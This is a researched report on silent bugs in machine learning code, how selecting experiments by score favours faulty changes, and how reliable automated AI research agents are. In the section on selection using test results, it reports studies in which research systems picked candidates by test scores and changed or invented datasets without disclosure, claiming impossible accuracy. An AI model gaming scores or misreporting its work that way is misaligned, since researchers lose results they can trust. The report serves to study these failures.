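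The results will date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39% of chains, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, completed 67%. OpenAI's models improved more slowly, from 45% for GPT-5.6 in July to 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 50% for GPT-6.1 in September. The results include no Google models. Several companies have since released newer models, which probably complete more chains.

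## Faults in machine learning code that raise no error

The benchmarks so far find regressions with tests that compare the code's output with a known right answer. Much of the code in machine learning research has no such answer, so it can contain silent faults, which produce wrong results without a crash, an error message or a failing test.

Machine learning code usually trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At each step, the program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight. An algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights.

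### Why these faults stay hidden

Nobody knows in advance what loss a new model should reach, since the experiment is meant to find that out. A test therefore cannot check the loss against an exact expected value, as it could for a shop's discount function. Single operations are easier to test. *TensorBench*, for example, could compare sparse multiplication in Scorch with ordinary PyTorch. But *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that even in library code, no general test oracle can reliably catch every silent bug, because the correct output depends on the operation, its input and the context.

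Training also compensates for some errors, because the optimiser reduces whatever loss the program computes and a somewhat wrong gradient often still improves the model. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) quotes one developer on bugs that set a parameter wrongly: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

If the score does look wrong, the code is only one possible reason. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones unless the program resets them to zero, and developers sometimes forget the reset. Hong, Sun and colleagues point out in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* that a developer who has made this mistake might improve the dataset, see a better score and conclude that the data had been the problem. Chance is another possible reason. Training usually starts from random weights and takes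 the data in random order, so two runs of the same correct code end with different scores.

Finally, evidence of a fault can take a long time to appear. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in training a model across several GPUs, in which the program looked up the wrong internal representations for some words. Its loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. Researchers would usually have no correct run to compare with.

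### A wrong average in widely used training code

In October 2024, developers fixed a fault in gradient accumulation, a technique for training with batches too large for a GPU's memory. The program splits each batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and only then updates the weights. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of 8 examples give an effective batch of 32.

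Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens. Suppose a batch consists of two micro-batches:

| | Tokens | Mean loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-batch 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Micro-batch 2 | 90 | 2.0 | 180 |
| Whole batch | 100 | 2.2 | 220 |

The faulty code averaged the two means and got (4.0 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 3.0 instead of 2.2. This gives the two micro-batches equal weight, so a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The gradient has the same wrong weighting.

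Training still runs and the loss still falls, because the faulty loss is a wrongly weighted average over all the tokens. The model learns too much from short texts and too little from long ones. If both micro-batches had 50 tokens, both methods would give 3.0, so a test with texts of equal length would pass.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the developers of a training library, the problem was first found in 2021, but the faulty calculation remained in common use until Benjamin Marie rediscovered the problem three years later. Adding up the gradients at higher precision made no difference, which counted against the popular explanation of rounding error. The Unsloth developers then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for all micro-batch sizes matched. The fix was to count the tokens in the whole batch first and divide by that total.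 They also worked with Hugging Face to correct the same fault in its training library.

It is less clear how much harm the fault did. The Unsloth developers showed that the final weights moved further from those of full-batch training as the number of micro-batches grew, but they did not report whether the models became worse at any task. Their proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If the short micro-batch above had a mean loss of 2.0 and the long one 4.0, the faulty average would still be 3.0, which is below the correct value of 3.8.

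Switching to gradient accumulation should work like a refactoring, because it is meant to save memory without changing the result. A coding agent could introduce a fault just by making this switch to fit a training script on a smaller GPU.

### Where the faults are and how they change the score

Most silent bugs are outside the model itself. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 27 of them from two earlier collections, and 21 were in places that a test of the model alone could not reach, such as the training loop, the data pipeline or the communication between GPUs.

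The compiler can introduce an error even if a researcher's code is correct. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in six successive calls. Once compiled, it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler reused an outdated version of the code.

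The table gives an example of a fault in each part of a machine learning program, with its most likely effect on the score.

| Place | Example | Likely effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | the program shuffles inputs and labels separately, so they no longer match | lowers the score | *torchtest2* |
| Loss and optimiser | the program never resets the gradients | lowers the score | Hong and colleagues |
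| Distributed communication | data goes missing in transfers between GPUs | lowers the score | *torchtest2* |
| Compiler | compiled code returns 5 instead of 6 | either direction | Li and colleagues |
| Inference (using the trained model) | dropout, a technique for training only, stays on | lowers the score | *torchtest2* |
| Evaluation | the program averages batch losses without allowing for batch size | either direction | Tambon and colleagues |

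The evaluation example involves the same arithmetic error as the gradient accumulation fault. Keras, a widely used machine learning library, averaged a batch of two examples with mean loss 10 and a batch of one with loss 9, and reported 9.5 instead of about 9.67. This affected only the reported loss, whereas in gradient accumulation the wrong average also changed what the model learned.

When a fault lowers the score, a researcher has a reason to look for it, but may instead abandon a good idea that was never properly tested. A fault that raises the score can be mistaken for a discovery. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports one such fault from the development of small language models. The models were supposed to learn to predict the next token without seeing it, but a piece of GPU code let some positions use information from that token, and the loss became very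 low.

The fault appeared only at a particular width, so tests on narrower networks had missed it. Sengupta exposed it by running the model at its real width and changing later tokens, which should not have affected the outputs at earlier positions. The loss was suspiciously low, but a smaller leak would be easier to mistake for a real improvement.

Other faults change something that nobody measures. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) reports a published program that accepts a random seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable, but never uses it. Anyone who reruns the program with the same seed gets a different split of the data, so they cannot reproduce the score, even though it may look normal.

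### What researchers have counted

The three studies below looked for silent bugs in public reports and discussions.

| Study | Reports searched | Silent bugs found | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras | 77 | wrong calculations, 30% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,542 closed reports mentioning torch.compile | 116 | faults in translating single operations or short sequences of them, 38% |
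| Hong and colleagues | 14,523 posts on the PyTorch forum | 365 | faults in training and execution, 54% |

These counts show which kinds of silent bugs occur, but not how likely a change is to introduce one. They also leave out every bug that nobody noticed. Tambon and colleagues, for example, kept only reproducible bugs that had been acknowledged by the developers and fixed.

Some of the Keras bugs were serious. In one, a model had 100% accuracy before a user saved it and 50% after reloading. In another, a user set the learning rate, which controls the size of the optimiser's steps, to zero, but the weights kept changing. Others were harmless, such as a progress bar that filled the screen. Wrongly displayed messages made up about a fifth of the total. The researchers surveyed 103 developers, and 73% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that cause crashes or error messages.

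The compiler study is the most relevant to current research, although its reports end in April 2025. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports from the preceding year as high priority, and 57 of these (19%) were about compiled models that silently gave wrong outputs. Crashes caused by the compiler were only slightly more common. One compiler bug stopped OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

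Li and colleagues ran five existing compiler-testing tools on 77 of these bugs, and together the tools found 26. They found none of the 15 that arose when the compiler recorded a model's operations or reused a stored record. Most of the tools run a compiled model once and compare its output with the original's, so they can't detect a program that first goes wrong on its fifth call. The researchers then built their own tool and found 23 new bugs in this heavily used compiler. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

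The forum study covers users' own programs, which are closest to the code that an AI research agent writes. The most common specific causes were a wrong loss or activation function (62 cases) and a missing or misplaced training step, such as resetting the gradients (56). The symptoms of a fault did not reliably indicate its cause.

The sample probably overrepresents beginners, who ask more questions. A language model with 74% accuracy did the initial filtering. In 40 cases, the problem was a badly chosen setting such as the learning rate, and many people would not call that a bug.

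Samsonau used a language model to search for problems in the published code of papers that apply machine learning to science, and a second model to check each finding. The second model upheld at least one finding in 24 of 32 papers. Many of the findings were minor, such as slow loops, so the results of those 24 papers are not necessarily wrong. The most serious group, which includes data leakage and missing gradient resets, had 21 findings, of which the second model upheld only five.

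Machine learning bugs are also hard to confirm. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) cites an earlier study by the same researchers that manually reproduced only about 3% of the deep learning bugs it examined. Bug reports often omit the data, settings or software versions needed to reproduce them.

### Data leakage

Researchers normally train a model on one part of the data and test it on another to estimate how well it will do on new cases. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or influences the choice of model, so the measured performance is too high.

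Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, 10,000 measurements of each, and labels for who is ill. Even if all the measurements are random noise, some will match the labels well by chance. If the researcher selects the ten best matches using all 100 patients and then sets aside 20 patients for testing, those ten measurements will tend to match the test patients' labels too. A model trained on them will seem to predict illness from noise. The correct program sets the 20 patients aside before it selects the measurements, so an edit that moves the selection above the split can introduce this fault.

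The harm from leakage varies. Scaling the measurements by an average that includes the test patients is leakage, but it often changes the score very little.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. It groups the errors into three broad types:

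- The program does not properly separate training data from test data.
- The model uses information that it would not legitimately have, such as a stand-in for the answer.
- The test data does not represent the cases that the scientific claim is about.

The 648 papers do not give a general rate of leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found problems, and the affected share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Some of the errors are in study design rather than in code. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

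The case that Kapoor and Narayanan examined most closely involved four papers claiming that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others had reused a dataset prepared that way, and the fourth had used proxies for the outcome as model inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. The errors were visible only in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

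### The smallest regression that a single run can reveal

Comparing one run before a code change with one run after it will usually miss a fault that changes the score by less than chance does. Chance variation is the standard deviation, *s*, of the scores from runs that differ only in their random seed.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed with the same standard deviation, *s*, before and after the change, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. With a threshold of 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or about 2.77*s*, chance alone produces a larger difference only 5% of the time. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this threshold for speech models.

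Several papers have estimated *s*. Sengupta estimated it for language models that use about 51 million parameters (weights) at a time, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated it for a model with 300 million. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the accuracy of models trained to reason in Greek. The last column gives the formula's result for each estimate.

| Measure | Standard deviation between runs | Threshold for two single runs |
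|---|---|---|
| Loss, Sengupta | 0.0036 | 0.010 |
| Loss, *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 0.0082 | 0.023 |
| Accuracy, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 4.4 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

A fault that lowered accuracy by 5 points would be a serious regression, but a single comparison in the Greek experiments would usually miss it. Even if a fault lowered accuracy by exactly the threshold amount, the measured drop would exceed the threshold only about half the time.

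Repeating the runs helps, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, a researcher needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* ÷ *d*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

runs of each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. If *s* is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each version, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With the 4.4 points from the Greek experiments, a fault that cost 1 point of accuracy would take about 304 runs of each version.

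The loss of a language model often varies much less between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.0082, 11 runs of each version would be enough to detect a rise of 0.01. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found that the loss of models with 111 million parameters varied very little, except at the highest learning rates. But an estimate from one experiment may not apply to another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, training on 960 hours of speech instead of 460 reduced the number of runs needed for one measure from five to one.

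Using the same seed before and after a change probably removes little of the chance variation if the change affects the arithmetic at all. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and varying only the order of the data gave 0.0072. Each was almost as large as the 0.0082 from varying both. The paper also cites earlier work in which a tiny disturbance early in training was enough to produce most of the variation in the final loss.

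Large models are expensive to train, so researchers often train each version only once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon at larger scales and cites two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method.

These limits do not apply when the old and new code can load the same trained weights, as in the MHCflurry port. But comparing them this way would not reveal a fault in the optimiser or the order of the data.

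## How selecting experiments by score favours faulty code

Many automated research systems decide which changes to keep by comparing scores, often from a single run of each version. A well-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in 2026. It improves the script that trains a small language model. An article from O'Reilly describes the loop:

1. The agent proposes a change and edits the training script.
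2. The script trains a model for five minutes.
3. The script measures the model's loss on text that was not in the training data.
4. If the result beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. If not, it reverts the change.
5. The next experiment starts from the version that is now the best.

Lower loss is better, but "raising the score" below always means improving it.

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied them to a larger model. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the training project, shows that the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours as a result. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch cut it to 1.65 hours.

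The improvement was almost certainly real. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.269 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests, while seven runs of the old version averaged 0.257. The agent had selected the changes by their effect on the loss of a model half as deep, so the gain carried over to a larger model and a different measure.

That evidence is for the 20 changes together, though, and a few of them could be useless or harmful. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents in a similar contest to train a model in as few steps as possible. Its researchers then tried removing the accepted components one at a time, while a model retuned some settings. This improved the record by about 20 steps, because some components were slowing training. They may have helped when the agents first added them and stopped helping as the rest of the code changed.

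Other systems use more elaborate searches. *Rehearse* (2026) describes how AIDE keeps a branching tree of scored programs and how evolutionary systems draw on an archive of them. Measured scores still largely determine which programs these systems build on.

### Why faults collect among the accepted changes

The argument that this kind of selection favours faulty code has five steps:

1. A score measures a program, and the program may not do what the idea called for.
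2. Some programs contain silent faults, which the agent does not notice.
3. If a fault lowers the score enough, the system discards a good idea along with the bad code.
4. If a fault raises the score, the system keeps it.
5. Real improvements are rare, so even a few score-raising faults can make up a large share of the accepted changes.

The O'Reilly article describes a case where a fault probably hid good ideas. Its author ran autoresearch overnight, and the agent kept nine of 40 changes. Each time the agent saved the script, a linter (a program that tidies code) lowered one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent missed the change because it checked the saved history rather than the file that ran. Experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. Some of those ideas were probably bad, but the agent could not tell which.

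Some faults raise the score, such as the one Sengupta found that let a language model use information from the token it was supposed to predict. A change can also raise the score without containing a bug. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that systems guided by one score can improve it by changing the random seed or narrowing the validation data.

Selection also removes a lot of faulty code. Most of the silent faults in the previous section's examples lower the score, so a system that reverts low-scoring changes would often reject them. The accepted code may therefore contain fewer faults than the proposed code, but the remaining faults are harder to find because the changes that introduced them scored well.

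The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes:

| Type of change | Tried | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, working code | 24 | 24 |
| Real improvement, broken code | 6 | 0 |
| No real improvement, but a fault that raises the score | 10 | 10 |
| No effect | 960 | about 10, by chance |
| Total | 1,000 | about 44 |

Only 24 of the 44 accepted changes, or about 55%, are real improvements. Faults that raise the score make up 1% of the changes tried but 23% of those accepted.

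More generally, let *r* be the number of real improvements, *b* the share of them lost to broken code, *f* the number of score-raising faults, *n* the number of changes with no effect, and *α* the share of those that pass by chance. The share of accepted changes that are real is then

*r*(1 − *b*) / (*r*(1 − *b*) + *f* + *αn*).

The share of accepted changes that are real improvements depends heavily on how many good ideas the agent has. At the same error rates, it would be 81% if 100 of the 1,000 changes were real improvements, and 16% if only five were. The share therefore falls as the easy improvements run out, even if the agent's code gets no worse.

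The estimate of 10 score-raising faults is the least certain number, because the counts of silent bugs so far do not measure how often a change introduces one. The 10 chance passes are easier to check. Suppose 960 changes have no real effect, and the agent keeps any that scores even slightly above the best so far. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new record, and so on, which adds up to about six chance passes on average. Real improvements along the way would raise the total, because each one sets a new baseline that later changes can beat by luck. Requiring a minimum gain would lower the total.

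### Accepted faults become the new baseline

An accepted fault also affects later experiments, since they start from the changed code. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) call this the "KEEP ratchet" in *AutoLR*, which describes a system that the Chinese internet company NetEase uses to improve recommendations in a gaming app. The system completed 1,586 evaluations and kept 3.8% of the changes in one part of the app and 5.0% in another.

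A single run could be enough to change AutoLR's baseline. The software had an option to require a larger gain when scores varied widely between runs, but it was switched off. Without repeat runs, the records cannot show how many of the accepted changes were real improvements. Some probably were, since nine updates that engineers selected for live tests produced gains with real users.

A fault and a lucky score have different effects once they are in the baseline. Suppose a program should score 80, but a fault in the scoring code adds 2 points, so the system records 82. A later improvement worth 1 point still raises the recorded score to 83, and the system keeps it. But if an agent repairs the fault, the score drops and the system reverts the repair.

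If the extra 2 points came from luck instead, the later improvement would typically score 81. The system would then reject a real improvement because it scored below the recorded 82. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this "lock-in". Their results are consistent with lock-in, but they did not isolate it from other causes.

Score-based selection can block correct repairs even when the score is accurate. In the port of STAR to Rust, overlapping bugs led the agents to undo correct fixes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) likewise notes that committing only improvements forces an agent into greedy hill-climbing, where every step must raise the score.

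### What a second test set repairs

A small test set can make even a harmful change look good. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the chance error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. About 16% of such changes will still seem to raise accuracy, and their average measured gain will be about 2.6 points by Hu and Tang's formula.

Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. Each system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items, and reused the same items in every round. They measured real accuracy on 600 other items. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

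In the main experiment, the final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than real accuracy when the system used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. The table shows averages from four further runs, in which a newer model started from an instruction that was already good.

| Task | Items used for selection | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
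| Sorting bank customers' messages | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Sorting questions by type | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

With 16 items, the system reported large gains that did not exist. These errors came from chance and from reusing the same items, so they would occur even if all the code were correct.

A second test set that the system never uses for selection can correct the reported gain. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unseen items, the average bias disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain. Measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

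It is less clear whether a second test set helps the system keep better changes. Hu and Tang chose a rewrite of the instructions by its score on half of the test items and accepted it only if it also scored better on the other half. With 16 items in total, the final instructions were on average 1.6 points less accurate than under the simple rule, though the difference could be due to chance. Splitting such a small set leaves only eight items for each decision.

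In the illustrative example, a second test set would remove nearly all of the 10 chance passes if they passed because the first set happened to suit them. Even if all 24 real improvements passed again, the share of real ones would rise only to about 70%, because the 10 faults could still be there. The result depends on where each fault is:

- **The program trained on the first test set.** The second set exposes the fault, provided the program has not trained on that too.
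- **The scoring code is wrong.** The fault raises the score on any test set that uses the same code.
- **The model can see the answer.** If a language model can see the next token, its loss will be too low on any text.

The second test also cannot recover the six good ideas lost to broken code, because the system has already discarded them. It doesn't help much with a change that passed because of a lucky training run either, because that run produced a model that really is slightly better and will probably do well on the second set too. Only retraining the model can show that the change itself made no difference.

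Finally, a second test set loses its value if the system keeps using it. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper warns that the chosen model may overfit that set, and recommends reserving separate data for the final reported results.

### When the score belongs to the code rather than the idea

A program can also beat other implementations of the same idea without containing any fault. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. AI agents made 3,048 attempts to implement ideas on 31 tasks, each of which was to predict a category from a table of data. Each idea's written description left some details open. One idea, for example, was to filter the features, which are the columns of data that the model uses.

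The main comparison covered 18 tasks with four ideas each. Agents wrote five programs for each idea, and the researchers picked the idea with the best average score and kept its best program. Agents also wrote 12 fresh programs for each idea, independently of the first five. The researchers then tested the kept program and the fresh ones on data they had not used to make the choice. They ran the comparison with two types of agent, one limited to four model calls and one that could read and edit files more freely.

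| Average gain over the starting program | Limited agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kept program, on the data used to choose it | about 0.7 points | about 1.5 points |
| Kept program, on new data | 0.48 points | 0.80 points |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |

The kept program's advantage over fresh ones was 0.38 points for the limited agent (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for the freer one (0.05 to 1.12). A researcher who reported the kept program's score as the value of the idea would have overstated that value.

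Ning and colleagues point out that the evidence for this is fragile. Their four primary tests instead examined whether some ways of combining several programs' scores led to better choices of idea, and none showed a clear difference. The comparison between kept and fresh programs was planned in advance but secondary, and a few tasks produced most of the effect. On the median task, the advantage was only 0.03 points for the limited agent and 0.02 for the freer one.

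The averages also count each failed program as a 10% loss of accuracy, so crashes and timeouts explain part of the difference. When the researchers compared only working programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, the advantages were 0.29 and 0.33 points. Excluding one task reduced the second figure to 0.01 points.

The advantage persisted on new data, so some of the kept programs were probably just better implementations, and reusing their code would be sensible. The advantage therefore does not show that the kept programs were faulty. But a claim that the idea works needs evidence from other implementations.

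The study also found both errors that the selection argument predicts. Under a rule that accepted an idea only if its average score beat the starting program's, the limited agent's results led to accepting a harmful idea on three of the 18 tasks and rejecting a useful one on five. The freer agent's results led to accepting a harmful idea on two tasks and rejecting a useful one on three. The researchers judged harm and usefulness by the fresh programs' average score, including the penalty for failures.

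Poor code could make an idea look much worse than it was. On a gesture-recognition task, one program got only 17% of its predictions right, compared with 68% for the starting program. The lower-scoring program had reached its limit of 300 training iterations before it converged. Its score alone is weak evidence of how well the idea would work with enough training.

### When selection uses the test results

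Researchers normally use validation data to choose between models and save the test data for a final measurement. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether automated systems follow this practice and looked for three other problems. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them.

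The researchers invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have seen it before. A system had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers then designed a separate experiment for each problem.

| Possible problem | How the researchers isolated it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | offered 20 datasets of graded difficulty under random names, with or without the best previous scores | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list; The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones when it saw previous scores |
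| Data leakage | flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that honest accuracy could not be much above 80% or 70% | neither system used the test data for training, but both sometimes replaced or cut down the data without saying so in the paper |
| Misusing metrics | offered two equally valid measures and added errors that made one look worse | no sign of choosing the flattering measure, but the choice depended on the order in which the task listed them |
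| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | reversed the test scores of five candidates while leaving their training and validation scores alone | both systems' choices shifted towards candidates with high test scores |

The label experiment shows how an undisclosed change can look like a breakthrough. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. In all five, it had used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset.

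The last experiment in the table is the most relevant to selection by score. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores. Afterwards, when that candidate had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems ran on models now more than a year old, and newer models may choose more carefully. But a better model would not fix the design flaw of giving the selection step access to the test scores.

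Luo and colleagues also tested how easily a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four problems when acting as a reviewer. For each problem, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The researchers had inserted some of the problems, including data leakage, by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them.

| What the reviewer received | Correct judgements, all problems | Correct judgements, data leakage |
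|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 80.0% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as guessing. Adding the logs and code helped a lot, because they show the experiments that the paper leaves out and what the program did with the data. Even then, the reviewer missed 22% of the problems and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of the flagged projects would have it.

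## How reliable automated AI research has been

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents have become good at building and running experiments but are much less reliable at drawing conclusions from them. An agent might, for example, do all the engineering correctly but test a good method on only 20 examples, find no effect and report that the method does not work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

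OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

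The definition sets no minimum success rate for the intern. OpenAI published newer success rates in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents still failed at most of these longer tasks a month after OpenAI declared its goal met.

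Reliability also differs widely between types of work, which the averages don't show. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An agent that watches a training run probably changes little code, so it has few chances to cause a regression. Inference code is closer to the compiler work in *TensorBench*, where even the best agent broke an existing test in 16% of its patches.

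In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop" (poor AI output), but they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team in return for three months with the best agents. People can find an agent very useful even if it often fails, as long as they can tell when it has failed.

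AI agents can probably be relied on for much of the engineering in AI research. OpenAI reports that agents are especially good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, and that fewer researchers now attend several teams' help sessions. When a broken experiment starts running again, that is fairly clear evidence of a repair, but the experiment may still not measure what the researcher wanted.

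### What counts as a success

For the September report, an AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the true success rate could be very different from the reported one. Suppose 30% of the tasks had uncertain outcomes and 46% of the others succeeded. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) to 62% (if they all succeeded).

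Silent faults can also inflate these success rates. If an agent writes an evaluation script that averages the losses wrongly, and neither the researcher nor the classifier notices, the task counts as a success. The rates are therefore more like the share of patches that pass the tests than the share that are correct.

In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions may have corrected mistakes that the agent would otherwise have built on.

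Part of the rise since March may come from a change in what researchers delegate, as The Rundown AI notes. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of run checks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If run checks grow from 20% to 50% of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%, although the agents are no better at either task. Conversely, if researchers give better agents harder work, the success rate will understate the improvement.

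Results can improve because agents get better or because people get better at delegating to them. OpenAI partly separates the two by grouping tasks by how long a person would need. But a three-hour check and a three-hour coding task are in the same group, even though one is much easier for agents. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would show how much of the improvement came from the agents.

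Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings and does not measure whether the work was correct.

### Agents working on unpublished research questions

The most detailed outside test of open-ended research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It uses "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it cannot look up the answer. The unpublished paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

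The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to GPUs and the open web, and instructions to write a paper worthy of a top conference.

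The authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, but the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem they met except a bug in the agent software, which the researchers had to patch. The problems they fixed included repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines, caused by a missing system directory. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

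The agents caught some of their own mistakes. In the project on tables, repeating the experiment with a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the personas project, the agent compared its method with a competing method that had the same training budget, and the comparison overturned its main claim. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the records of their model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

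The conclusions were the weak part of the research. The agent on the tables project tried six hand-designed ways of detecting a change from the model's internal workings. None worked well, so it concluded that the internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's measurements may all have been accurate, but six failures are weak evidence about the methods it had not tried.

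An AI reviewer had already raised this objection. The agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent, so it could have run broader experiments. But both agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both also stopped exploring too soon. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after about five hours, when a quick test gave a positive result.

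These mistakes would be hard to find with software tests, because the code did what the agent intended. Like a silent fault that lowers the score, they can still cause a good idea to be abandoned on bad evidence.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance either, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses when the researchers repeated one project with it in Codex.

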